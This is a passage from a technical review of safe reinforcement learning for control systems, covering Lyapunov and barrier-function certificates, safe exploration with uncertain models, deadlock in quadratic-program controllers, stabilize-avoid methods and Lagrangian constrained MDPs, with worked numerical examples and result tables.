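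They compared this design with three others that used less prior knowledge, running each design 25 times. A trial ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

| Actions available to the agent | Goal reached, first 10 tests | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
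| The same two and two constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | time limit |
| Two constant torques | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | time limit |
| Two constant torques and a balancing controller, with no energy target | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | time limit |

Only the agent that had to use the good controllers reached the goal in every trial; making them available alongside other options was not enough. The restriction also left that agent about 12 per cent slower in the end than the least restricted one. A pendulum gains energy slowly when it moves slowly, so it is faster to push against the motion near a turning point and reverse quickly. This briefly lowers the energy, which the Lyapunov condition forbids.

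Perkins and Barto note that the energy limit can serve as a safety constraint, because excess energy could damage equipment. But the limit also held in the second and third designs, which switched off the torque at energy 2 as well. The Lyapunov condition added a guarantee that the agent would reach the goal.

In a noisy version of the task, random disturbances acted on the angle, and the agent had to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright. No controller can do this indefinitely against Gaussian noise. Under any controller, the pendulum eventually returns to the range with probability one, but this guarantee gives little information about how long a violation lasts. In the first test trial of 999 seconds, the pendulum spent an average of 468 seconds outside the range for the agent with Lyapunov-based controllers and 922 seconds for the agent with constant torques.

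For a three-joint robot arm, Perkins and Barto built a component that resembles a later safety filter. It lets a proposed controller act only if that controller lowers the Lyapunov function fast enough, and otherwise substitutes one that does. All of these designs require a model good enough to show that each controller lowers the Lyapunov function.

### Safe learning with an uncertain model

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), the next state is h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a known model and g is its unknown error. The agent starts with a policy that works near the target. It must improve this policy and learn about g without failing, where failure means leaving the region of attraction. Exploratory actions must not carry the system out of this region, and policy updates must not shrink it.

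The agent learns g with a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted next state μ and a standard deviation σ for each state and action. More data nearby make σ smaller. The true next state must lie within βσ of the prediction for all states, actions and rounds of data at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here 1 − δ is the confidence level. One choice that achieves this is

β = B + 4s√(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

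where s measures the noise in the measurements, I is the most information that the measurements taken so far could give about g, and B is an upper limit on a norm of g, roughly on how large and irregular the model error is. The designer has to supply B, which takes over the role of the disturbance bound in robust control.

The prediction also limits the Lyapunov function after the next step. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then v(next state) is at most v(μ) + L_v βσ. In principle, the agent has to check that this upper limit lies below v(x) at every state in a level set. Since there are infinitely many states, Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid and ask for a larger fall:

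upper limit on v(next state) < v(x) − Kτ, with K = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_f and L_π are the fastest rates at which the dynamics and the policy can change. Between a state and its nearest grid point, the action differs by at most L_π τ, the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and v(next state) by at most L_v L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The last term in K covers the change in v(x). If every grid point in a level set passes, v also falls at every state between them, and the level set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

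In the road example without wind, take v = x² on the interval from −4 to 4. Then L_v = 8, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so K is about 24.3. At x = 3 the next state is 2.6 and v falls from 9 to 6.76, a drop of 2.24. If the prediction can be off by 0.1, v can be off by up to 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves 1.44 of the drop to cover the gaps between grid points. The test passes at this point only if τ is below about 0.059, so the grid points must be less than 0.12 apart.

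The points nearest the target fail on any grid, however fine, because v is almost flat there. At x = 0.5, v is only 0.25, but the test on this grid requires v to fall by more than 1.4. The theory therefore treats the initial policy as passing in the small region where the designer already knows that it is stable. Without that knowledge, a grid test could establish only ultimate boundedness.

The practical algorithm repeats four steps:

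1. It adjusts the policy by gradient descent on the estimated future cost, plus a penalty at grid points where v might not fall enough.
2. For the new policy, it finds the largest c for which every grid point in the level set V(c) passes the test. If the region has shrunk, it can return to the previous policy.
3. Among the states in V(c) and the actions whose next state would certainly remain in V(c), it picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome.
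4. It drives the system to that state, tries the action, and adds the measurement to the model. If exploration approaches the edge of V(c), the current policy takes over.

An exploratory action may raise v as long as the next state stays in the level set, because the policy will bring the system back from anywhere inside. This gives the agent more freedom than the controllers of Perkins and Barto, which had to lower L with every action. As data accumulate, σ shrinks, more grid points pass, and the certified region grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues analyse an idealised version that finds the best policy exactly. They prove that after finitely many measurements, the agent can safely explore at least as much as a hypothetical agent that learns the effects of actions on v to within a chosen accuracy. This exploration guarantee does not cover the practical algorithm.

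### The pendulum experiment and its premises

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on a simulated pendulum balanced upright. The known model had too small a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and worked only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 data points, it controlled the pendulum much better, and the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one while staying inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

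This definition of failure suits the task because the motor is too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle, so a pendulum that leaves the region of attraction falls over. The experiment had no other constraint, such as a wall or a speed limit.

The experiment also relaxed the theory by fixing β at 2. The theoretical value is very cautious, and the researchers wanted to learn from fewer data. They acknowledge that the guarantee then holds for each state separately rather than for all states together. An interval of two standard deviations around a Gaussian prediction misses about 5 per cent of the time, which would mean about 50 misses on average over 1,000 grid points. The actual risk is hard to calculate because neighbouring predictions tend to be wrong together, but the theorem's joint confidence level no longer applies.

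The theorem itself has four main premises:

- The dynamics are deterministic and Lipschitz, which means that there is a known limit on how fast the next state changes with the state and action. Noise may affect the measurements but not the motion, so the guarantee covers model error and leaves out wind.
- The statistical model is well calibrated, so that its intervals contain the true dynamics with the stated probability. For the Gaussian process, this depends on a correct B.
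- The designer supplies a Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the energy of the known model as a candidate. A poor choice can leave much of the true region uncertified, whatever the amount of data.
- An initial policy already stabilises the system in some region around the target. The designer can often derive one from h, since most models are accurate near the state for which engineers built them.

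These premises are demanding, and the first separates the method most from the strict standard. In the road example, a policy certified without wind can have a region of attraction that reaches almost to 5, but a steady wind of 0.2 drives the vehicle off the road from any position beyond 4.

### Value functions as Lyapunov functions

For the pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's *value function* as the Lyapunov function instead of designing one by hand. The value function here is the total future cost from each state, which the learning algorithm estimates anyway. They state that value functions are Lyapunov functions if the cost is positive everywhere except at the target.

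Without discounting, the claim is correct. The total future cost v(x) is the cost r of the current step plus v(next state), so v(next state) = v(x) − r, which is smaller than v(x) because r is positive. (The paper prints the final inequality the wrong way round.) But the experiment uses discounted costs, for which

v(x) = r + γ v(next state), so v(next state) = (v(x) − r)/γ.

This is smaller than v(x) only if r > (1 − γ)v(x). When γ = 0.99, for example, the cost of the current step has to exceed 1 per cent of the value.

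The condition can fail even when the system reaches its target. Suppose a system moves from state A to state B and then to the target, where it stays at no cost. The step from A costs 0.5, the step from B costs 10, and γ = 0.9. Then v(B) = 10 and v(A) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. v rises on the first step because that step's cost, 0.5, is less than (1 − γ)v(A) = 0.95.

With heavier discounting, the best policy may not be stable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses a system in which the next state is 2x + u and each step costs x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises this system only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2, it multiplies the state by about 1.38 at each step, so the state grows without limit. The discounted cost is still finite, about 2.24x², because the discount shrinks later costs faster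 than they grow, so a finite value function does not show that a policy is stable.

The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues tests whether v falls, so the mistake in the general claim does not by itself make the algorithm unsafe. An unsuitable value function would fail the test and produce a small certified region or none. Designers who skip the test and treat a learned critic (the network that estimates values) as a stability certificate lack this protection.

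### Attraction to the safe states

In *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems*, Han, Tian and colleagues (2020) argue that checks on a grid limit the earlier approach to simple systems with few state variables. Their method uses no model. It connects stability to constraints by measuring distance from safety instead of distance from a target, as the classical definition does. A nonnegative function c(s, a) increases with danger, such as a car's distance from its lane. The system is ultimately bounded in this sense if, whenever c starts at or below b, it falls to η or below within a finite time and stays there.

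Han and colleagues argue that constraint satisfaction is fragile without attraction, meaning that the system returns after a disturbance. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a Lyapunov function to limit expected cumulative cost, but methods like this do not ensure such a return. A slight disturbance may therefore cause violations that never occurred in training. The criticism is fair for a policy that meets a cost limit only under training conditions.

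This argument is weaker against robust constraint satisfaction, which already covers every disturbance up to the bound. Attraction helps when a disturbance exceeds that bound. A vehicle at x = 4.5 is outside the robustly safe set for winds up to 0.2, so no policy can guarantee its recovery. But if the wind drops, the steering rule brings it back to 4.4, then 4.28, and eventually to the middle.

Han and colleagues' theorem divides the states into an inner set, where c is below η, and an edge set, where c is at least η. It requires a function L that stays between α₁c and α₂c. Averaged over the states that the policy visits, the edge set's contribution to L must fall by more than α₃ times its contribution to c. It follows that after some finite number of steps the system never enters the edge set again, and that until then the expected value of c at each step is below α₂b/α₃ + η. If this bound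 is below the permitted limit, the expected cost stays within the limit at every step.

The second result applies to an average over trajectories, so some trajectories may exceed the limit while the system settles. The ceiling can also be loose. For two simulated walking robots, one of the algorithms used L = c and α₃ = 0.2, which gives a ceiling of 5b + η.

If its condition holds, the first result guarantees that the probability of being in the edge set eventually becomes exactly zero. Few noisy systems can satisfy that condition. A system with Gaussian noise cannot, because the noise can always move the state back into the edge set. The algorithms check the condition on a finite sample of transitions, which cannot show that a probability is zero. Han and colleagues acknowledge that sampling introduces an error and leave its size for future work.

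They built two algorithms on the theorem. The *Lyapunov-based soft actor-critic* (LSAC) extends SAC with a second critic that learns L. It trains the policy to earn reward and penalises violations of the condition on L, with an adjustable weight on the penalty. LSAC reuses old data and is meant to produce a safe policy only by the end of training. The other algorithm, *Lyapunov-based constrained policy optimisation*, changes the policy in small steps and checks the condition on fresh data each time. It is meant to keep the policy safe during training too, if the initial policy is safe, but it needs much more data.

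The researchers tested LSAC on five simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In one, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The reward was highest at x = 6, but the cart had to stay below x = 4. The other tasks limited the position of a moving point, the speed of two walking robots and the altitude of a quadrotor. LSAC learned safe policies on all five and kept violations close to zero even during training, while a version of SAC with a limit on total cost failed to find a safe policy on some. On the cart task, c becomes positive at x = 3.2, before the cart reaches the limit. This warning zone may explain part of the low violation count.

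The second algorithm also had almost no violations. Constrained policy optimisation, its counterpart without the Lyapunov condition, earned slightly more reward on three of the tasks but violated the constraints far more often.

To test recovery, the researchers subjected ten trained policies per method to disturbances that were absent from training. They started the cart between 4 and 5, beyond its limit, and pushed the moving point with forces of different strengths, running 500 episodes at each setting. LSAC recovered more often than the other two methods, though not from every disturbance. This supports the claim that training for attraction makes a policy more resilient, but a measured success rate does not identify a region from which recovery is certain.

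As the researchers lowered the limit on the cart's position step by step from 4 to 0, LSAC stayed safe but earned less and less reward. At a limit of 0, only one position was safe, and the agent dropped the pole almost at once.

### Learned and multi-step certificates

Several recent methods train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function. Kushwaha and Biron describe a common training loss, the *empirical Lyapunov risk*. For each sampled state, it adds one penalty if v is negative and another if v is rising. It also penalises any nonzero value of v at the target. When no model is available, the algorithm estimates v's rate of change from two successive states. Kushwaha and Biron cite a 2025 method by McCutcheon and colleagues that combines this kind of loss with SAC.

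A loss of zero shows only that no sampled state broke the conditions. The value of v may still rise between samples, and a trained agent may visit states unlike those sampled. Some work uses weaker "almost Lyapunov" conditions, which allow violations in small enough regions of the state space without losing stability. Kushwaha and Biron say one open problem for Lyapunov methods is whether certificates are valid when they rely on approximation or when the data shifts. They see systems with many state variables, or with states the agent can only partly observe, as the main obstacle to wider use.

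The pendulum in the study by Berkenkamp and colleagues has two state variables, angle and speed, and a grid can cover them. The agent that flew the quadrotor in the study by Han and colleagues received 15 numbers at each step, 12 for the aircraft and 3 for its target position. That is far too many for a grid, so sampling was the only practical way to check the stability condition.

Long and colleagues make certificates easier to find by relaxing the requirement that v fall at every step. Their *generalised* Lyapunov function must fall only in a weighted average over the next M steps:

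(σ₁v(x₁) + σ₂v(x₂) + … + σ_M v(x_M))/M < v(x),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the states that follow x. The weights σ are zero or more, may depend on x, and must average at least 1. If v were at least v(x) at all of the next M states, the left-hand side could not be smaller than v(x). So v must drop below its current value at some point within M steps. By repeating this argument, and limiting how far the state can stray in between, they prove convergence.

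The example with states A and B passes this test. From A, the next two values of v are 10 and 0, and their average of 5 is below 9.5. From B, both values are 0. A discounted value function that fails as an ordinary Lyapunov function can therefore still prove stability.

Long and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step stability tests on the system 2x + u. Both tests add a quadratic term to the value function and solve a set of matrix inequalities. The policy is stable for every γ above 1/3, but the one-step test certifies stability only above 0.809. The multi-step test lowers this limit to 0.623 with M = 2 and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, and the limit approaches 1/3 as M grows. The gap arises because the one-step inequalities are conservative. An ordinary Lyapunov function, x², exists throughout the stable range, since it decreases whenever the policy shrinks the state.

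For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues add a neural network to a trained agent's value function and learn the network and the weights σ together. They report certificates for policies trained on simulated tasks from Gymnasium and the DeepMind Control Suite. When they trained a controller and its certificate together, the multi-step condition gave a larger formally verified region of attraction than the one-step condition.

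An ordinary Lyapunov function guarantees that the system never leaves a level set it has entered. The generalised function gives up this part of the guarantee, because v may rise for up to M − 1 steps and the system may leave the set before it returns. In the small example, the states with v up to 9.5 include A but not B, so the system leaves this set on its way to the target. Long and colleagues also show how to construct an ordinary Lyapunov function from a generalised one. The system stays inside the level sets of the constructed function, but these can have a different shape from the original ones, so a designer who wants to keep the system away from an obstacle has to check the new sets instead.

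## Where stability and constraint satisfaction come apart

Proving that a system is stable does not prove that it is safe, because stability and safety are different kinds of property. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) explains the difference using a distinction from the study of computer programs, where Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety in 1977. A *safety* property, such as staying inside a constraint set, means that bad things do not happen, while a *liveness* property, such as convergence to a target, means that good things eventually happen.

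The argument "stable, therefore safe" needs four premises:

- The target state satisfies the constraints.
- The system also satisfies them on its way to the target.
- The stability result still holds when disturbances act on the system.
- The task has a target state at which the system can settle.

Designers can easily check the target state itself. The other premises can each fail in a simple example.

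### Violations on the way to the target

Take a system whose state consists of two numbers and follows the rule

x_{k+1} = A x_k, with A = [[0.9, 2], [0, 0.9]].

At each step, the first coordinate becomes 0.9 times its current value plus twice the second coordinate, and the second becomes 0.9 times its current value. The first could be a vehicle's offset from the middle of a road, and the second its heading error. The constraint is that the first coordinate stays between −5 and 5.

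Both eigenvalues of A are 0.9, so the state converges to zero from every starting point, and the region of attraction is the whole plane. From (0, 1), however, the first coordinate after k steps is 2k × 0.9^(k−1). It is 2, 3.6 and 4.86 after the first three steps, stays above 5 from step 4 through step 21, and peaks near 7.75 at steps 9 and 10. The state therefore violates the constraint for 18 consecutive steps.

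The usual repair is to find a level set of a Lyapunov function that fits inside the constraint set. A system that starts in such a set never leaves it, so it never breaks the constraint. For a linear system, a standard choice is v(x) = x'Px, where P solves

A'PA − P = −I.

Here A' is the transpose of A and I is the identity matrix. The equation makes v fall at each step by the squared length of the state. In this example, P is approximately [[5.26, 49.9], [49.9, 1061]], and the largest level set that fits inside the constraint set is v ≤ 73. The starting state (0, s) has v = 1061s², so it lies in this set if s is at most about 0.26.

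This certificate is correct but conservative. The peak from (0, s) is 7.75s, so all starts up to s = 0.645 are safe, and the level set leaves out about three fifths of them. A better function, the square of the first coordinate plus 111 times the square of the second, also falls at every step and certifies starts up to 0.47. Another candidate is the largest value, over all k ≥ 0, of 1.001^k times the size of the first coordinate after k steps. It shrinks by a factor of at least 1.001 per step and certifies starts up to about 0.639, but the designer must already know where every trajectory goes to compute it.

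Ames and colleagues raise another objection to level sets. A Lyapunov condition prevents the system from leaving the chosen level set and any smaller one it has entered. On the example road, a vehicle at distance 1 from the middle could not move to distance 2, although both positions are far from the edges. A learning agent needs to make such moves to gather data. A barrier function only prevents the agent from crossing the outer boundary, so the agent can move freely inside.

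### Stability without disturbances

A stability certificate can cover states that are unsafe once a disturbance acts. In the road example, where the next state is 1.2x + u + w, the steering rule's region of attraction extends almost to 5 in still air, but only positions up to 4 are safe in winds of up to 0.2.

The two-coordinate system is far more sensitive. If it starts at its target, (0, 0), and a disturbance adds 0.03 to the second coordinate at every step, the second coordinate approaches 0.3 and the first approaches 6, passing 5 at step 32.

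*Input-to-state stability* extends the usual definition to systems with disturbances. It requires a bound of the form

distance from target at step k ≤ F(initial distance, k) + G(largest disturbance),

where F shrinks to zero as k grows, and G is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with its size. Near the middle of the road, the steering rule gives a next state of 0.5x + w. If the wind never exceeds b, the vehicle's distance from the middle after k steps is at most 0.5^k times its initial distance, plus 2b.

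A designer who knows b can check whether this bound stays within the constraint, and the result depends heavily on the size of G. Every stable linear system is input-to-state stable, including the two-coordinate one, but in that system a steady disturbance of size b eventually moves the first coordinate by 200b. Even from a perfect start, the system can tolerate a steady disturbance of at most 0.025 without violating the constraint.

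Farther from the middle of the road, the control reaches its limit and the simple formula no longer applies. The vehicle then stays between −r and r if b is at most 1 − r/5. For r = 4.5 the tolerable wind is 0.1, and for r = 4 it is 0.2, which matches the robustly safe set. The analysis accounts for the difference between 5 and 4 by giving each level set its own permissible disturbance. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020) calls this property, that the system stays in the set whatever the disturbance, key for certifying safety in real-world applications.

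Input-to-state stability also remains informative when the designer has underestimated the wind. Near the middle, a wind twice as strong pushes the vehicle at most twice as far off course. Robust constraint satisfaction guarantees nothing once a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) extends the idea to safe sets. Suppose a filter uses h = 3 − x and, ignoring the wind, never lets h fall by more than half in a step. Wind can lower h by up to a further 0.2, so the next h is at least h/2 − 0.2. This keeps h from dropping below −0.4, so the vehicle never goes beyond 3.4. The vehicle can leave the intended set, but only by an amount that depends on the wind.

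### Safe tasks without a resting point

A system can also be safe without being stable. Suppose a street sweeper on the example road must keep moving back and forth between −3 and 3. It can stay within the road's edges at all times, even in the wind, but it never settles. This behaviour has no Lyapunov function for a single target state, and a controller that required x² to fall at every step would prevent the sweeper from moving away from 0. Patrolling and surveillance tasks also require repeated movement without settling.

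van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering for Liveness*, study such tasks through *recurrence*, which requires a system to return to a given set within a time T whenever it leaves. One of their examples is a drone that moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and can determine its position only in certain regions. The regions and the gaps between them all have length π, and the drone must not go without a position measurement for longer than π time units. A filter that kept the drone inside the regions at all times would confine it to the first one forever. Recurrence allows it to cross the gaps and reach a goal two regions further on.

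The filter relies on a backup controller that can bring the system back to the set within a shorter time T_b. A barrier function keeps the system in states from which the backup controller can do this. A clock measures how long the system has been outside the set, and the backup controller takes over once that time reaches T − T_b.

In a simulated race, a drone had to fly through two gates and never lose sight of all seven beacons for more than 6 seconds at a time. The return time was 2.2 seconds, so the drone could follow its racing controller for 3.8 seconds after losing sight of the beacons. The backup controller intervened twice, and the drone passed both gates. The guarantee assumes an exact model without wind. It also covers only the return to the set, so a drone that must avoid walls needs a separate constraint for them.

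### Demanding stability and constraint satisfaction together

Many tasks require both properties. Adaptive cruise control should bring a car to the speed that the driver has set, but must also keep a safe distance from the car ahead. If the car ahead is slower, the controller cannot do both. Ames and colleagues resolve such conflicts with a quadratic program that combines a Lyapunov function V with a barrier function h. In a simple version, the controller chooses at each moment the action u and a slack variable δ that minimise

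|u|² + pδ²,

subject to two conditions:

- rate of change of V ≤ −V + δ
- rate of change of h ≥ −h

The slack lets the controller relax the Lyapunov condition, with a penalty set by p. The barrier condition has no slack, so safety takes priority over progress towards the target. If h is a valid barrier function and the actions have no limits, the program always has a solution. If the actions are limited, even the barrier condition alone may be impossible to satisfy.

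In reinforcement learning, the agent proposes an action and the program adds a correction. In their review, Kushwaha and Biron describe a cart balancing a pole near the end of its track, where keeping the cart on the track may require the Lyapunov function to rise for a while. They also point out that executing a different action from the one the agent proposed can bias the agent's updates and make it harder to tell which decision led to which result. Of the methods they review, these combined programs scale worst as the number of state variables grows.

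Slack keeps the program solvable but removes the guarantee of convergence. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) shows where such a system can come to rest away from its target. This can happen even with no obstacle nearby. Suppose a single state x changes at the rate x + u, with V = x²/2 and p = 5. The program then brings the system to rest about 0.63 from the target, because pushing harder at that point would increase the |u|² term more than it would reduce the slack term. The distance from the target is √(2/p), which shrinks as p grows but never reaches zero.

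### Deadlock at an obstacle

Obstacles create a more persistent problem. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) simulates a vehicle that can move in any direction on a plane and should reach the origin. A circular obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2, where x₁ and x₂ are the vehicle's horizontal and vertical positions.

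At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), V can fall only if the vehicle moves down, which the barrier condition rules out. Without slack, the Lyapunov condition would require a downward speed of at least 2.25, so no action could satisfy both conditions. With slack, the optimal solution is to stand still. The vehicle then stays safe but never reaches its goal, which is called *deadlock*.

Moving sideways doesn't help, because V has a local minimum along the obstacle's edge at this point, where it equals 10.125. Any route past the obstacle must cross the height x₂ = 3.6, where V is at least 12.15 outside the obstacle. V would have to rise by about 2 before it could fall again, and nothing in the program rewards this. The resting point also attracts other trajectories. In the simulation, even a vehicle that started far from the obstacle, at (4, 4), failed to reach the origin.

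*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that unwanted equilibria can also arise outside the combined program, when a filter corrects a controller that already stabilises the system. The paper gives examples with attracting equilibria for a large class of controllers and filter settings, even when the safe set is convex. Filtered systems can also circle endlessly or move away without limit. A designer who adds a safety filter to a stabilising controller therefore has to prove stability again.

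Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Reis and colleagues rotate the Lyapunov function around the target while the system moves, so that its slope does not line up with the obstacle's edge. In their simulations, all trajectories then reached the origin. The theorem rules out equilibria on the boundary but requires enough independent controls to push the state in every direction. Tan and Dimarogonas object that the proof only assumes that the enlarged program has a solution.
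- Tan and Dimarogonas modify the program so that it has no unwanted equilibria in the interior of the safe set and makes the target locally stable. This needs no assumptions beyond those of the original program, but it removes only one type of equilibrium on the boundary.
- Hybrid controllers add a memory variable and switch between control rules. Above the obstacle, a continuous rule that steers left on one side and right on the other must have a point in between where it does neither. A controller with memory can commit to one side. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) notes that continuous controllers have more difficulty with deadlock, and that an earlier switching design worked only for particular arrangements of flat-sided safe regions.

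### Learning to stabilise and avoid

The quadratic program optimises only for the present moment, so it does not account for the later benefit of a detour. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) instead optimises over whole trajectories. The aim is a policy that brings the system to a goal set and keeps it there without ever entering a forbidden set, from as many starting states as possible.

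Staying at the goal is a stricter requirement than reaching it. In one example, an agent controls the acceleration of an object on a line, and the goal is to be at position 1, at any speed. A policy that minimises the time to reach the goal passes through it at speed and then swings back and forth forever, whereas one that minimises the total future distance from the goal arrives later but stays there.

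So and Fan assign a cost l to every state outside the goal set and minimise the total cost, subject to c ≤ 0 at every step, where c is positive in the forbidden set. A common approach would add a penalty for violations to the cost and raise its weight until they stop. If some starting states make a violation unavoidable, the weight keeps rising and training becomes unstable. So and Fan avoid the weight by introducing a cost budget z. For each z, the agent minimises

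the larger of (the highest c along the trajectory) and (total cost − z).

The method then uses the smallest z for which this value is zero or less. Suppose a direct route costs 3 and has a highest c of 1, while a detour costs 5 and has a highest c of −1. With z = 2, the direct route scores 1 and the detour 3, so the agent takes the unsafe route. With z = 5, the direct route still scores 1 but the detour scores 0. The smallest z that works is 5, so the agent takes the safe detour.

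So and Fan train a policy for many budgets at once with EFPPO, a modified version of PPO, and then train a second network to predict the right budget for each state. They compare EFPPO with ordinary PPO under different penalty weights, with CPPO, which adjusts the penalty weight automatically, and with PPO-SIS, which learns a safety certificate along with the policy. The tasks are to hold an object within a range of positions, to stop a simulated one-legged hopping robot at a given place without letting it fall or tilt too far, and to hold an F16 fighter jet at low altitude inside a narrow corridor. Each table cell gives the share of trajectories that never violated a constraint, followed by the share that stayed in the goal set for the last 50 steps.

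| Method | Object on a line | Hopping robot | F16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 55% / 100% | 0% / 89% | 0% / 92% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 61% / 100% | 68% / 66% | 66% / 74% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 100% / 100% | 4% / 9% | 0% / 9% |
| CPPO | 100% / 100% | 72% / 9% | 83% / 1% |
| PPO-SIS | 100% / 18% | 0% / 8% | not tested |
| EFPPO | 100% / 100% | 83% / 84% | 82% / 84% |

The table shows that stability and constraint satisfaction can occur separately. Without a penalty, PPO stabilised the jet in 92 per cent of the trials and broke a constraint in every one of them. CPPO kept the jet within its limits about as often as EFPPO but almost never brought it to the target altitude.

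EFPPO was the only method that did well on both measures in the two harder tasks. At least two thirds of its trajectories must have been both safe and stable, though the two rates don't give the exact share. Some violations may have been unavoidable, because the safe set for these tasks was unknown and the starting states came from a simple box. On the object task, where the safe set was known, EFPPO's only advantage over CPPO and the heavily penalised PPO was a slightly lower cost.

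These are success rates in simulation, and they do not certify any set of states. The method needs a simulator. According to So and Fan, it does not account for errors in the model, which could compromise both safety and stability on a real machine.

### When a stability certificate implies constraint satisfaction

Part of the confusion between stability and constraint satisfaction arises because stability can refer to different sets of states. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) observes that an asymptotically stable set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in it never leaves. If the set contains only permitted states, stability therefore implies constraint satisfaction from every start inside it. If the set is a single target state, invariance shows only that a system already at the target stays there.

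For a Lyapunov function v, a level set V(c) guarantees robust constraint satisfaction under these conditions:

- V(c) lies inside the constraint set, and the system starts in V(c).
- In every state of V(c), the policy chooses an action that the constraints permit and the actuators can deliver.
- From every state of V(c), every allowed disturbance leads to a next state in V(c).
- The designer has verified this for all states in V(c) and for the policy that is actually running, and the allowed disturbances cover the errors of the model.

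On the example road, v = x² with c = 16 satisfies them all, because its level set is the robustly safe set from −4 to 4. With c = 20 the level set still fits on the road, but the wind can push the vehicle out of it.

Under these conditions, v may rise inside V(c) as long as it never exceeds c. The function h = c − v is then a barrier function in the least restrictive sense, since it only has to remain non-negative. A designer who needs only constraint satisfaction can therefore drop the convergence requirement, which allows the street sweeper to keep moving.

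*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves that this kind of proof exists in principle for every robustly safe system, because each one has a barrier function in the form of a Lyapunov function for the stability of a set. However, finding that function can be as hard as solving the original problem. In the two-coordinate example, the function that certified nearly all the safe starts was available only because a formula gives every trajectory in advance.

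## Limits on the expected cost of violations

When designers cannot find a certificate proving that a system will stay inside its constraint set, they often limit the average cost of violations instead of trying to exclude them. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) sets this kind of limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory of CMDPs in a 1999 book. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that research on safe reinforcement learning has mainly focused on limiting the expected cost rather than the risk of unusually high costs.

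### How the framework works

A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. A CMDP adds a cost for each step and a *cost limit* d. If C_k is the cost at step k, a policy π has the expected cost

J_C(π) = E[C_0 + γC_1 + γ²C_2 + …],

where E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. Among the policies with J_C(π) ≤ d, the agent looks for the one with the highest expected return. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

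This framework is appealing mainly because cost has the same additive form as reward, so any method that estimates expected return can also estimate expected cost. The agent can train a second critic to predict the future cost from each state, just as the first predicts the future reward. The designer only has to supply a signal that registers a cost when a violation occurs, and does not need a model of the dynamics, a barrier function or a bound on the disturbances.

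If the model is known and the numbers of states and actions are finite, linear programming can solve the problem exactly. The unknowns are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these unknowns, and additional linear equations keep the unknowns consistent with the model's transition probabilities.

When the limit applies to expected cost, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a vehicle can take a fast route with a cost of 10 or a slow route with no cost, and the limit is 5. The best policy takes each route with probability 1/2. Its expected cost is 5, which meets the limit, but half of the trips have a cost of twice the limit.

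### Lagrangian methods

For large problems, the usual approach turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise the expected return minus λ times the expected cost. It also adjusts the weight by the rule

λ ← the larger of 0 and λ + α(J_C(π) − d),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. With d = 25 and α = 0.01, an average cost of 65 raises λ by 0.4, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The weight acts as a price on violations, which rises until the agent can no longer profit from exceeding the limit.

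A limit on expected cost spares the designer from guessing the right penalty, which can be difficult. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ignored the constraint and accumulated huge costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

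An adjustable weight reacts only after the cost has risen. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that Lagrangian methods ensure safety once the policy has converged, but guarantee nothing about the policies they produce during training. In the experiments by Achiam and colleagues, the four-legged robot approximately met its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply because the weight could not adjust quickly enough to the new behaviour. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

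Chow and colleagues note that the alternating updates can be numerically unstable, and that nobody has established in general how quickly they converge.

### Constrained policy optimisation

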